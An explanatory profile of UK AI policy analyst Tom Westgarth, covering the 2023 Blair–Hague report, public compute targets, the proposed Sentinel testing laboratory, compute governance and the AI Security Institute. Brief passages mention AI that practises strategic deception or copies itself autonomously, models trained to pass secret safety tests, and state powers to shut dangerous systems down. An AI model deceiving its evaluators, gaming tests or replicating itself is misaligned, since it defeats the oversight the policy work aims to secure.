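# Tom Westgarth on UK compute strategy and frontier AI regulation

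## Tom Westgarth's career and which views can be called his

Tom Westgarth works on artificial intelligence policy in Britain. He has worked for the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a think tank, and for the British government, and is now head of growth at Fractile, a startup that makes AI hardware. In June 2023 he and three co-authors wrote a report on AI that Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, published under their joint names.

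Three positions recur in his work. The first is that Britain should build far more public computing power for AI. The second is that it should tie regulation of the most capable AI systems to a state research laboratory, since nobody yet knows how to test such systems reliably. The third is that it should reform its machinery of government, which is too slow and too short of technical expertise to build computers or run laboratories at the pace AI requires. The positions depend on each other, since officials need to be able to run a large model in order to examine it.

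Much of the record is joint work, though, and some of it is attributed to an institute rather than to any person. Working out what Westgarth himself believes requires checking the dates and title pages.

### From Oxford Insights to Fractile

Westgarth began working in AI policy in about 2020. In a 2025 issue of his newsletter, listed on Reletter's directory page *Future 2.0*, he wrote that he had worked in the field for five years. One of his early jobs was at Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments on technology. In an old Twitter biography, preserved in upcarta's *Tom Westgarth*, he described himself as "thinking about the politics of technology" there.

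In 2021 he and Andrew Bennett founded TxP, a community for people interested in technology and policy. The two wrote a manifesto in 2022 and launched an essay prize in 2023 on how to get a "stuck" Britain moving, with money from Emergent Ventures, a grant programme led by the economist Tyler Cowen. TxP belongs to what its members call the progress movement. In *Join the UK Progress Idea Machine* (April 2025), Westgarth and Bennett write that the movement's members think scarcity and a weak state hold Britain back, and that economic growth should win most trade-offs. So Westgarth approaches AI regulation wanting more technology, sooner. The June 2023 report has the same slant, recommending rules that go well beyond the government's proposals but are meant to attract more companies than the European Union's approach would.

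Around the start of 2022, Westgarth had not yet held a full-time think-tank job. By February 2023 he was working on a TBI paper about science and technology, the first that Blair and Hague issued together. His post *Science and tech policy agenda Tony Blair and Lord Hague* summarised the paper for the Progress Forum, a discussion site, and likened the two men's collaboration to Barack Obama and Mitt Romney making a joint political statement. He complained that Labour and the Conservatives argued about little more than the percentage of national income to spend on research. The proposals he picked out included a new science office spanning Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, and government-led AI systems for public services, with the supercomputers to support them. He had therefore highlighted public compute and reform of the state before the AI report existed, but not rules for advanced AI.

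That had changed within three months. On Twitter on 4 May 2023, Westgarth (2023) welcomed an AI paper from another think tank, Onward, and listed alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and compute among the areas policymakers needed to focus on. A reply the same day referred to TBI's own forthcoming work on AI, which appeared in June.

Westgarth moved into government around the turn of 2025 as a short-term secondee, mostly at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 13 January 2025 he used his newsletter, *Future 2.0*, to appeal for people to help deliver the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Labour government's new programme for AI. According to his 2026 essay *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, he took part in the early days of the Sovereign AI Unit and worked on funding for OpenBind, a consortium producing data on how small molecules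 bind to proteins, and for the Encode fellowship in AI for science. He says he also helped design a first programme for allocating compute and supported the department's work on what became the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, which directs up to £137 million to the field.

Westgarth's secondment ended in 2025, probably in the second half of the year, and he then moved to Fractile. An issue of his newsletter from about that time, "In Memory We Trust", takes its central image from the "memory wall", a problem more for hardware engineers than for policy analysts. Memory can't supply data to a chip as fast as the chip can calculate.

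The job gives him a commercial interest in compute policy. A government that buys more AI hardware, or that prefers British suppliers, enlarges the market for companies like his employer. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* review of January 2026, ministers said the Sovereign AI Unit would use its funding to help scale British AI companies "in critical parts of the value chain", and chips are arguably the most critical part. Westgarth discloses his employment in his newsletter profile. The interest does not apply to the June 2023 report, which he helped to write about two years before he took the job, but it does bear on what he has written since. In the 2026 essay, he criticises government lawyers for being too cautious about state support for companies. He may well be right, but young hardware firms would be among those to gain from a less cautious approach.

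### Compute, training runs and the frontier

"Compute" means the chips, data centres, software and power that train and run AI systems, and also the amount of calculation those systems perform. Most of that calculation happens on accelerators, chips that carry out many simple sums in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first developed for video games. GPUs also suit neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, which learn from examples by adjusting very large sets of internal numbers. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, June 2023) dates the breakthrough to 2012 and a model called AlexNet, which combined new ideas in network design with GPUs.

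A training run is the computation that produces a model. The system repeatedly makes predictions about a body of data and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 operations a second. At exactly that speed, a run of 10^25 operations would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days nonstop. Each use of the finished model takes additional compute.

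Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In spring 2023 it meant GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released that March, and a handful of rivals. Frontier models become ordinary within a year or two.

Compute is central to the June 2023 report because Westgarth and his co-authors considered it the main driver of progress at the frontier, ahead of better algorithms. They put the cost of the largest training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and expected billion-dollar runs soon. They projected that if the compute behind leading models doubled every six months, it would grow about a million-fold in a decade (20 doublings). They did not expect that pace to hold fully, so they added a slower case based on Moore's law, in which doubling every two years would make a given model 32 times cheaper to train after a decade.

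The difference between these two numbers matters for policy. The million-fold figure includes growth in what companies are willing to spend, and describes how far the leading companies might get. The 32-fold figure describes how cheaply others could follow, so a model that only a few firms can afford today comes within reach of many more by the end of the decade. Macon-Cooney and colleagues cautioned that large language models, text-producing systems such as GPT-4, might not lead to human-level general intelligence at all, and that smaller specialised models would have value of their own.

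Compute is also physical and expensive. A government can buy it for its researchers, and it can ask who else is using it and how much they use. This is why compute appears in Westgarth's proposals for both growth and safety.

### Britain in spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. In March the government received the Future of Compute Review, an independent study of the country's computing needs, and published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, each in its own sector, with no new law or regulator for the time being.

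In April the government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described as a body for research on AI safety with £100 million in funding. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products are built. The government was also preparing a global summit on AI safety for the autumn and was reportedly pressing for an AI watchdog in Britain, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The contrast between its light-touch approach at home and its international ambitions was easy to criticise. Taylor Wessing described the June report as "highly critical" of the government's approach.

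The paper called the government's compute review and taskforce important steps, but argued that Britain needed to go much further and faster.

### What the report was for, and who wrote it

TBI published *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) on 13 June 2023. Its title page lists four authors, Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth, and below them seven contributors. The public saw it as the work of Blair and Hague, who appear as its joint sponsors and both signed the foreword.

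The authors wanted to bring urgent issues to policymakers, recommend immediate action where a clear plan was possible, propose long-term goals where the route was still unclear, and work out how government would have to change. They said nobody could yet write a definitive plan for AI. They thought the matter was urgent because the technology was developing quickly and unpredictably, because it might come to have great power over work and society, and because too few people understood it. Those people, they wrote, were mostly in private laboratories and "definitely not in the Whitehall system". They also thought Britain relied too heavily on Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

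The three positions follow fairly directly from that diagnosis. If the expertise and the machines are in private hands, a state that wants to judge advanced AI has to acquire some of both, and a civil service of generalists will struggle to do it. The weak point is the step from "the state lacks expertise" to "the state should build its own", because a government could instead contract outside evaluators or rely on an ally's institutions.

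### Whose view is it?

Only the views in work Westgarth wrote alone can be called his without qualification. This work is mainly his social media posts and his newsletter, except for the issues he wrote with Bennett and others. It also shows where he has changed his mind. Before he joined the government, he thought it lacked good ideas more than anything else. After his year there, he called this "a mistaken belief".

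Westgarth very probably wrote *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, the Progress Forum post that launched the June 2023 report, though the post's text does not name its writer. The writer had worked on the February paper with Hague and was "only three years out of uni", which fits Westgarth's career beginning around 2020. Westgarth had also summarised the February paper on the same forum and given his Twitter handle as the contact. Because his authorship is an inference, claims that rest on the post alone should carry a "probably".

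The post is useful because its writer chose to highlight nine of the long report's dozens of recommendations, including a much larger public pool of accelerators, reporting of the biggest training runs, and Sentinel, the proposed national laboratory. It is also blunter than the report in places. The writer complains of "Whitehall generalists" handling highly technical questions, and warns that Britain risks going backwards if "the usual suspects" decide who gets compute funding. Some details also differ. The post has an exascale computer arriving by the end of 2023, while Blair and Hague, in their June 2023 foreword, ask for one within a year.

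*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a second post about the report, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many people concerned with AI risk use. Someone at TBI wrote it, and most of it reproduces the report's pages on Sentinel. Nothing in it links it to Westgarth in particular, so it is evidence of what TBI was promoting and to whom, rather than of his own views.

When a paper names Westgarth as an author, its main recommendations can be called his, and equally his co-authors', but not every sentence can. The two most important are the June 2023 report and *Governing in the Age of AI*, a TBI paper of May 2024 on using AI to change how the state works. ICTlogy's bibliography entry *Westgarth, Tom* credits the second paper to Alexander Iosad, D. Railton and Westgarth. On 20 May 2024 he announced in his newsletter a TBI report with Faculty, a British AI company, which appears from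 its date and subject to be the same paper. But the announcement is weak evidence that he wrote it, because it shows little more than that he wanted people to read it. He also used the newsletter to publicise a Blair–Hague report on biotechnology.

TBI has published much more on the same subjects, but not all of it can be attributed to Westgarth. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a September 2024 paper on a possible AI bill, is a joint position paper by people from industry, universities and civil society. Margetts, McBride and Mökander (2024), in *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, name Helen Margetts and Robert Trager among its co-authors and list keeping regulation sector by sector among its recommendations. Nothing links Westgarth to it. The institute's later paper on science, *A New National Purpose: Accelerating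 UK Science in the Age of AI*, welcomes the government's sovereign AI team and urges ministers to direct the team's resources to areas of scientific excellence. Westgarth had worked with that team, but this advice should be attributed to the institute.

The politicians' views are also distinct from those of their staff. Blair and Hague (2025) were speaking for themselves when they presented the government's plan as a chance for the country to get back on track in *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way*. Official strategies to which Westgarth contributed as a secondee express the policy of the ministers who approved them, whatever he may have drafted.

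## The case for ten times more public computing power

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) reported that Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity in late 2022, and that its fastest machine ranked 28th. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also a vice-president of research at Google, led the five-member panel that wrote it. The panel wanted an AI Research Resource (AIRR), a public pool of computing power for academic and commercial researchers, to open by summer 2023 with at least 3,000 "top-spec" accelerators. It also wanted an exascale supercomputer by 2026, for climate models and engineering simulations as well as AI.

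The panel proposed to start at once with 250 petaflops, a quarter of exascale speed, and add the rest within two years, because much of Britain's scientific software could not make good use of an exascale machine until programmers had rewritten it. It thought 3,000 accelerators would let every AI researcher in the country run experiments and still leave room for some large training runs.

Three months later, Macon-Cooney and colleagues rejected both numbers. They estimated that the exascale machine would let the entire British state train about one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done it, and that scientists in other fields would be using much of the machine anyway. The AIRR's 3,000 accelerators were a tenth of what OpenAI had used on a single model. The group asked for 30,000, with regular reviews to update the figure, and for exascale capacity within a year, by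 mid-2024.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues allowed for renting, since a government can rarely buy and build a supercomputer in twelve months. Renting also suited their wider argument about flexibility. Officials like long contracts and outright purchase because these look cheaper, but the group called the savings "inflexibility discounts" and considered them a bad bargain when the technology changes every few months. Ghahramani's panel put the working life of computing hardware at five to seven years.

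They did not put a price on the 30,000 accelerators. They estimated that the government was spending £200 million to £300 million a year on AI, and said Britain would have to find extra money on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway, by cutting other commitments. They took the figure of 30,000 from the size of the cluster they believed OpenAI had used, not from a survey of what British researchers needed. It is therefore a fairly poor guide to how much Britain should buy, though it is a good measure of how far behind Britain was.

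### A worked example

The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the speed the chips achieve together:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4's training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI models, estimates it at about 2×10^25 operations. Nvidia rates its A100, the standard AI chip when OpenAI trained GPT-4, at 3.12×10^14 operations a second (312 teraFLOPS). Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 35 per cent of that rate.

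Then 30,000 chips together perform about 3.3×10^18 operations a second and finish the run in about 6.1 million seconds, or 71 days. Epoch's more exact figure of 2.1×10^25 operations gives 74 days. With 3,000 chips, the same run takes about two years, and by then the model would be out of date.

This comparison is for 2023, and it makes the case for the larger number look stronger than it is. Macon-Cooney and colleagues named no type of chip, but Ghahramani's panel specified the best available. By 2023 that arguably meant the H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, which is about three times as fast at this kind of arithmetic. With 3,000 H100s, training would take a little over seven months. But no public facility gives one team its whole machine. A group that got a tenth of a 30,000-chip cluster would have only 3,000 chips, and a pool of 3,000 shared among the country's researchers would hardly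 ever be used to train a large model.

### Access to models and the power to regulate

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the AIRR to give qualified researchers access to frontier models as well as hardware. It would host open models on public machines and make agreements with the companies that owned closed ones. Researchers would also get cloud credits. Startups could adapt a leading model without paying to train one, and developers would not have to release the model's weights, which anyone could then copy. The arrangement would also provide a controlled setting for testing models for risks.

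They link compute to regulation by arguing that the state cannot regulate what "it neither understands nor can predict". That is a claim about expertise, but it bears on compute because officials have to run a model to examine it. This seems right, but examining a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Zvi reported in *DeepSeek v3* that in December 2024 a developer ran one of the strongest openly available models on eight accelerators, though at a tenth of the speed it should have reached. A serious testing programme would need many more than eight, because its staff would retrain models and run thousands of trials, but it would not obviously need 30,000. No amount of public hardware helps with a closed model such as GPT-4 unless its owner agrees to give testers access.

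### Counting other countries' computers

TBI was already planning to compare countries' computing power before the June 2023 report. An unsigned TBI post published by techUK, *International Collaboration to Prevent the Next Digital Divide* (2022), announced a National Compute Index as a way to spot new inequalities between rich and poor countries. A year later the index became TBI's *State of Compute Access* (2023). Omdia, a market research company, gathered data on 25 indicators for 55 countries, and TBI sorted the indicators into seven categories. The index covered chips as well as the reliability of the power grid, undersea cables and the supply of trained staff.

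TBI placed Britain among the "established powers", with Canada, France, Germany and Japan. It ranked Britain second in the world for investment in quantum computing and found that it had the best access to computing courses in Europe. But in 2023, Meta bought 30 times as many H100 AI chips as the British government procured for the AIRR. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 150,000 that year, which implies about 5,000 for the AIRR.

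The comparison fairly shows who was buying, but it is weaker evidence of what Britain lacked. Meta runs services for billions of people, while the AIRR serves researchers, and the comparison leaves out all the computing power that British universities and companies rent from the cloud. The Tony Blair Institute nevertheless used the study to repeat the call for 30,000 GPUs. The study's steering committee included people from Oracle, Fujitsu and the British chip company Graphcore, all of which sell computing hardware or services. The acknowledgements do not mention Westgarth, so the study is best treated as the institute's rather than his.

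The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* described the first edition as the earliest global benchmark of national compute, and complained that few leaders knew what compute their countries had or would need. The uncertainty about future need also applies to the figure of 30,000. Nor can the number of chips show whether a scheme would bring broad public benefit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that interviewed policymakers and experts in several countries about public compute, said the central difficulty was working out which schemes would.

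### DeepSeek and the efficiency objection

At the end of 2024, it began to look as though a frontier model might need fewer chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V3, a model that competed with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and news that its training had cost $6 million spread worldwide. DeepSeek's technical report supports that figure, within limits. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with American export rules, for a little under two months. That came to 2.788 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 an hour. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), pointed out that Meta had used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train the largest Llama 3 model, eleven times as many, for what looked like a weaker result.

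So DeepSeek trained V3, a model better than the original GPT-4, on fewer chips than the 3,000 that Westgarth and his co-authors had called too few. V3 also took somewhere between a sixth and a third of the computation that Epoch attributes to GPT-4. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter (internal number) per token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24 operations. A reply to Artemium in *Artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, put the total higher, at about 6×10^24.

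The $6 million figure excludes most of the work. DeepSeek's engineers stated that it covers only the official training run, not their earlier research or their experiments with designs, algorithms and data. Because it is a notional rent, it also excludes salaries and whatever the company paid for its cluster. These omissions matter a good deal for a public research facility, because researchers would use it for experiments that mostly fail, rather than for a single run of a known recipe.

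Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) presents a broader version of the objection. It argues that by mid-2024 developers were gaining less and less from adding data and computing power, and had begun to shift from expensive initial training to cheaper fine-tuning and to models that "reason" for longer before they answer. But longer reasoning also uses compute every time somebody asks a question. Efficiency gains also aren't limited to laboratories with few chips, because DeepSeek published its methods and a laboratory with fifty times as many chips can use them too.

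Macon-Cooney and colleagues partly anticipated this. They expected better algorithms to make existing compute go further, and they recommended funding an open multilingual model for researchers because a comparable one had cost £1.5 million to train. DeepSeek therefore weakens their benchmark more than their conclusion. Matching GPT-4 was a poor basis for sizing a public cluster because the cost of matching it was going to fall sharply whatever Britain did.

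### Chips that wait for memory

The move from training models to running them changes what a government should buy. Westgarth's newsletter essay "In Memory We Trust" illustrates the memory wall with a picture of Hadrian's Wall. He writes in its opening lines, reproduced by Reletter, that AI policy has gone from "esoteric blogging forums" to the centre of international trade.

AI chips can take much longer to read a model from memory than to do the calculations. A model with 30 billion parameters, each stored as a two-byte number, occupies 60 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to produce one token (a piece of a word). An H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes about 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's full speed. The calculating parts of the chip are idle for the rest of the time. Operators reduce this idle time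 by serving many users at once, using each reading of the model for all of them, but each user still has to wait for the reading to finish.

A cluster that can perform many operations per second may therefore still be slow at the work people increasingly want from it. In an interview summarised in Web Summit's *Next generation AI compute* (2025), Walter Goodwin, the chief executive of Fractile, similarly named memory bandwidth as the main limit on how fast models produce text. Fractile, where Westgarth now works, designs chips to get past that limit, so Goodwin has a commercial interest in making this case, but the physics is not in dispute. Neither the demand for 30,000 accelerators nor the plan for 3,000 specified anything about memory.

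### Catching up, and with whose chips

A harder objection is that the British state could never have caught up with the private laboratories, even with ten or a hundred times the planned compute. The June 2023 report's own figures show this. Its authors assumed that the compute used to train leading models doubles every six months. At that rate, it grows 256-fold in the four years after OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the 30,000 A100s that could reproduce GPT-4 in 71 days would need about fifty years to train a leading model of 2026. Newer chips would shorten that time considerably, but only if the Treasury kept buying them. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 Nvidia GPUs on a single site by the end of 2024.

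Macon-Cooney and colleagues could reply that they wanted public researchers close enough to the frontier to understand it, not a state rival to GPT-4. They proposed access to private models because Britain would not be building its own. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it fits poorly with their argument for it, which compared Britain's plans with OpenAI's training cluster.

In its July 2025 paper on AI infrastructure, TBI advised Britain to lead in deploying AI rather than in training frontier models. This shifted the emphasis from how large a model the country could train to how widely it could use models built by others. TBI had already called for AI in public services and cloud access to existing models in the 2023 report, so the change was not a reversal. This was the institute's advice and does not show what Westgarth thought.

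Deployment does not reduce dependence on American companies and may well increase it, because Britain would run American models on American chips, quite possibly in American-owned data centres. Renting exascale capacity in 2023 would have had the same effect, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65 per cent of the global cloud market by the Tony Blair Institute's count. Macon-Cooney and colleagues doubted that Britain should simply import ever more chips. They proposed using supercomputer contracts to support British industry and commissioning a report on semiconductors within six months, which would consider subsidies even for chips that were not cutting-edge. They also warned that promising British chip firms might leave. Graphcore, the best known of these firms, sold itself to the Japanese group SoftBank in July 2024.

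### What Britain built

The exascale machine did not arrive within a year. Sunak's government chose Edinburgh as the site in October 2023, but the new Labour government shelved the project in August 2024, along with further money for the AIRR. Ministers said their predecessors had promised £1.3 billion, including £800 million for Edinburgh, without setting the money aside. The call for multi-decade investment had been meant to prevent this kind of stop-start funding.

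Five months later, in January 2025, the UK government reversed its policy again and accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan's recommendation to expand sovereign compute at least twentyfold by 2030. That is twice the multiple Blair and Hague had asked for, but over about five years instead of one, and from a later starting point. In June the government restored the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised an extra £1 billion for compute to make Britain, as Goodman reported in the *Law Society Gazette*, "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". Goodman thought the plans still lacked a strong digital infrastructure.

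The Compute Roadmap of July 2025 turned the twentyfold promise into a target of 420 "AI exaflops" for the AIRR by 2030. AI exaflops measure the fast, low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks, whereas the exascale target of 2023 referred to the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in the AIRR, opened fully in July 2025 with about 21 AI exaflops, and roughly a fifth of an exaflop at high precision.

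Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators, and Dawn, its smaller partner in Cambridge, has about 1,000 from Intel. So two years after the June 2023 report, the AIRR had some 6,500 accelerators, more than twice what Ghahramani's panel had recommended but less than a quarter of what Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted. The shortfall is smaller when measured by speed. Isambard's chips belong to the H100's generation and together match about 17,000 A100s, enough on the assumptions above to train GPT-4 in four months. Britain thus got more than half the computing power of 30,000 A100s, but a year late, when GPT-4 was no longer the model to match.

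The pool was still growing in 2026. In January the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge site six times as powerful. That buys perhaps a thousand top-end accelerators, so the total number of chips was probably still far below 30,000 late in the year. The bigger change was in who used them. The Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million to spend, began backing individual British companies, partly by giving them compute. In July 2026 *AI safety and sovereignty*, a commentary from the law firm DWF, called the government's general progress "plodding" but described the unit's support for two companies, Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine, as tangible help. Cosine is developing its own model with computing power from the AIRR. This is within the spirit of the 2023 report, which proposed cloud access for startups as well as researchers. But officials now choose which firms get a scarce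 public resource, and their choices leave fewer GPU-hours for university laboratories.

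## Rules for the most capable models and a state laboratory to test them

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote in June 2023 that "regulation is research; research is regulation," meaning that a state cannot write good rules for systems it cannot examine. Nobody has a theory that predicts what a large model will be able to do. Engineers build these models mostly by trial and error, and people keep discovering new abilities in models that are already on sale. A regulator of frontier AI therefore has to work out what to measure before it can test a model, and has to do so again for each new generation.

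That is true of only some rules. Parliament can't sensibly limit how much help a model gives to someone making a pathogen until there is a reliable way to measure that help. But it could make companies report accidents, or protect employees who raise the alarm, without any new science. Macon-Cooney and colleagues did say that Britain could not wait for the research before regulating. But their slogan is still a convenient excuse for waiting, and at the end of 2026 Britain has a respected research institute but no law on frontier AI.

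### Sentinel

Sentinel was the placeholder name for the national laboratory that would do this research. It would develop ways to examine advanced models, understand their inner workings and contain them, while also devising rules. It would have to keep some tests secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model on the questions, and the model would pass without being any safer.

Sentinel would also keep Britain and its partners close enough to the cutting edge to give governments advice they could trust. For example, it might judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown. The idea of a slowdown is surprising because its proponents generally wanted more technology, sooner. Sentinel's remaining objective was to fund kinds of AI that are easier to interpret and control, because Macon-Cooney and colleagues worried that private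 companies were focusing too much on large language models.

They expected Sentinel to fail unless the government met four conditions. The laboratory needed enough money to work at the frontier, and they gave DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide. They preferred having no laboratory to having one too small to matter globally. Sentinel also needed the freedoms of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research that Parliament had exempted from some of the usual rules on procurement and disclosure. Its head had to be a technical expert, perhaps someone who had led a frontier company's laboratory. Finally, it needed tight security, both to contain dangerous models and to stop hostile states from stealing them.

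Companies might at first pledge to hand over their models' code. If enough countries agreed, the law could require them to, and participating governments could refuse to buy a powerful model until Sentinel had evaluated it. Britain would start alone and invite allies to join without charging them a premium. Within about five years the laboratory would become the "brain" of an international regulator that worked like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

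Macon-Cooney and colleagues also compared Sentinel to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but did not explain how a laboratory open to foreign members would keep its secrets. The comparison is also awkward because CERN publishes its results freely, which a laboratory holding dangerous models could not do. The atomic agency's inspectors rely on treaties that have no equivalent in AI.

### Keeping track of large-scale compute

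Sentinel could examine only the models it knew about. Macon-Cooney and colleagues therefore wanted the state to influence AI development through computing power, an approach known as compute governance. A government can give compute to people who lack it, restrict it to approved users, or monitor who uses how much.

The restriction they proposed covers only the AIRR, the public pool of compute. Under tiered access, researchers who wanted a lot of compute would have to accept outside scrutiny and show that they were using it responsibly, while those who wanted a little would face fewer demands. The idea came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks. It is cheap and hard to object to, but it would mostly apply to the wrong people, because companies that train frontier models own their clusters or rent them commercially. The Competition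 and Markets Authority, which deals with monopolies and consumer protection, was also an odd choice to explore the scheme.

Customer checks would reach further, requiring cloud providers to establish who was buying very large amounts of compute for AI, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Providers might also compare the names with a blacklist. Macon-Cooney and colleagues credited the idea to CLTR, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and OpenAI, which expected it to affect only "a handful of customers". The checks might catch a front company that rented ten thousand chips from one provider in Britain, but would miss a company with its own data centres, or a customer who split the order between providers or placed it in another country.

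For monitoring, they wanted AI companies to report any training run above a compute threshold, such as the amount used for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate of that amount is about twice the threshold in the EU AI Act and a fifth of the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Cloud providers that helped run finished models on a large scale would also have to report.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues left open whether any of this reporting by AI companies should be compulsory. They wrote that companies should be "required or encouraged" to do it, and the forum post that launched the report, probably by Westgarth, hedges in the same way. The choice matters because careful companies will probably report their training runs voluntarily, but the state most needs reports from the less careful ones.

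### A regulator in stages, deepfakes and agents

The group wanted Britain to broadly follow American standards at first, while letting its companies volunteer to be assessed against European ones so that they could export. Britain would later set up its own regulator alongside Sentinel, and might diverge from the United States as its expertise grew. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought the EU was likely to over-regulate and that Washington was too reluctant to build expertise in government. They saw room for a country with fairly light rules and a regulator that understood the technology. But American standards turned out to be a poor basis for this plan, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and individual states began to write their own laws.

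The group wanted faster action on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Following recommendations from Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI, they proposed that AI companies label synthetic media and embed signals that make it easier to detect. They also proposed that social media platforms remove unlabelled deepfakes or pay fines, and that political advertising not use deepfakes. Labels help when producers are honest, but fraudsters will use tools that don't add them, so platforms still have to recognise those fakes. In October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, still began its list of harms with deepfake fraud and tools that generate fake nude images.

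The group's most drastic suggestion was that governments discuss whether to ban highly capable agents internationally. It said these AI systems, which carry out tasks on their own, might "ultimately prove too dangerous" to develop. It also listed AI that copies itself autonomously and AI that practises strategic deception as candidates for a ban.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues were right to single out capable agents in 2023, but governments let the time for a ban pass, and by 2026 a ban would have meant withdrawing tools that many organisations were already using. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reported that in August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre was advising organisations on how to deploy agents safely, by restricting what they can reach, logging what they do and keeping a way to "pull the plug". Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*,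 reported that members of the House of Lords had called for the state to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

### From the taskforce to AISI

The Foundation Model Taskforce was already doing some of what Sentinel was meant to do. On 12 June 2023, the day before the report came out, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The report may have encouraged these decisions, but it was not their only cause, since the government had already begun this work.

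| | Sentinel, as proposed in June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, 2023 | AISI, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Test, understand and control advanced AI; help to shape regulation | Research the safety of large models and promote their use | Test the most advanced models and study their risks |
| Budget | No figure; DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a guide | £100 million at the start | About £400 million to the end of the decade, as planned in 2024 |
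| Legal powers | None at first; possible later by international agreement | None over companies | None over companies |
| Access to models | Pledges first, perhaps a legal duty later | Voluntary promises from three companies | Voluntary, including some models before release |
| International role | Grow into the "brain" of a global regulator | Prepare for the Bletchley summit | Work with a network of similar institutes |

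AISI's mission is close to Sentinel's, but its budget is far smaller. Its £400 million is spread over six or seven years, which makes its yearly funding roughly a fifteenth of DeepMind's old annual budget. By the standard of Macon-Cooney and colleagues, a laboratory with so little money was not worth setting up. Yet AISI now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and a cross-party committee of MPs calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise. Macon-Cooney and colleagues seem to have overestimated the budget needed because they based it on a company that builds frontier models, and testing a model costs far less than building one.

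Westgarth appears to think well of AISI. In August 2025 he praised the work its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had done there. AISI was part of the department where he had been on secondment, so this was praise for a colleague rather than an independent assessment.

### Ageing thresholds and borrowed access

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it. Even on the slower of the 2023 report's two projections, the cost of a $100 million training run falls to $3 million within a decade, so university departments may have to file reports. But better algorithms also let developers build capable models without crossing the threshold. For example, a threshold set at GPT-4's training compute would have missed DeepSeek's V3.

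Macon-Cooney and colleagues offered GPT-4 only as an example, and an official could revise the threshold every year. Their proposal to make cloud providers report large-scale use is now more relevant than the training threshold, because newer models do more of their computation while answering questions. A threshold is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, but it is still a reasonable way to decide which companies to question first.

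A laboratory that also regulates may lose its independence. Companies share more with a scientific adviser than with a body that can fine them, and a regulator that designs its own tests may be slow to admit that they don't work. The 2023 report mostly avoids this problem by making Sentinel an adviser to a separate regulator, although the forum post calls Sentinel itself a "regulator". Even with a separate regulator, the laboratory could get too close to the companies. AISI has a reason not to embarrass a developer over its current model if it needs that developer's goodwill to see the next one.

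AISI also cannot count on that goodwill. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that ministers had worked in recent weeks with AI companies and the American government "to retain access" to models before release. The talks ran from a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, and AISI was soon evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but ministers would hardly have needed them if the access had been secure.

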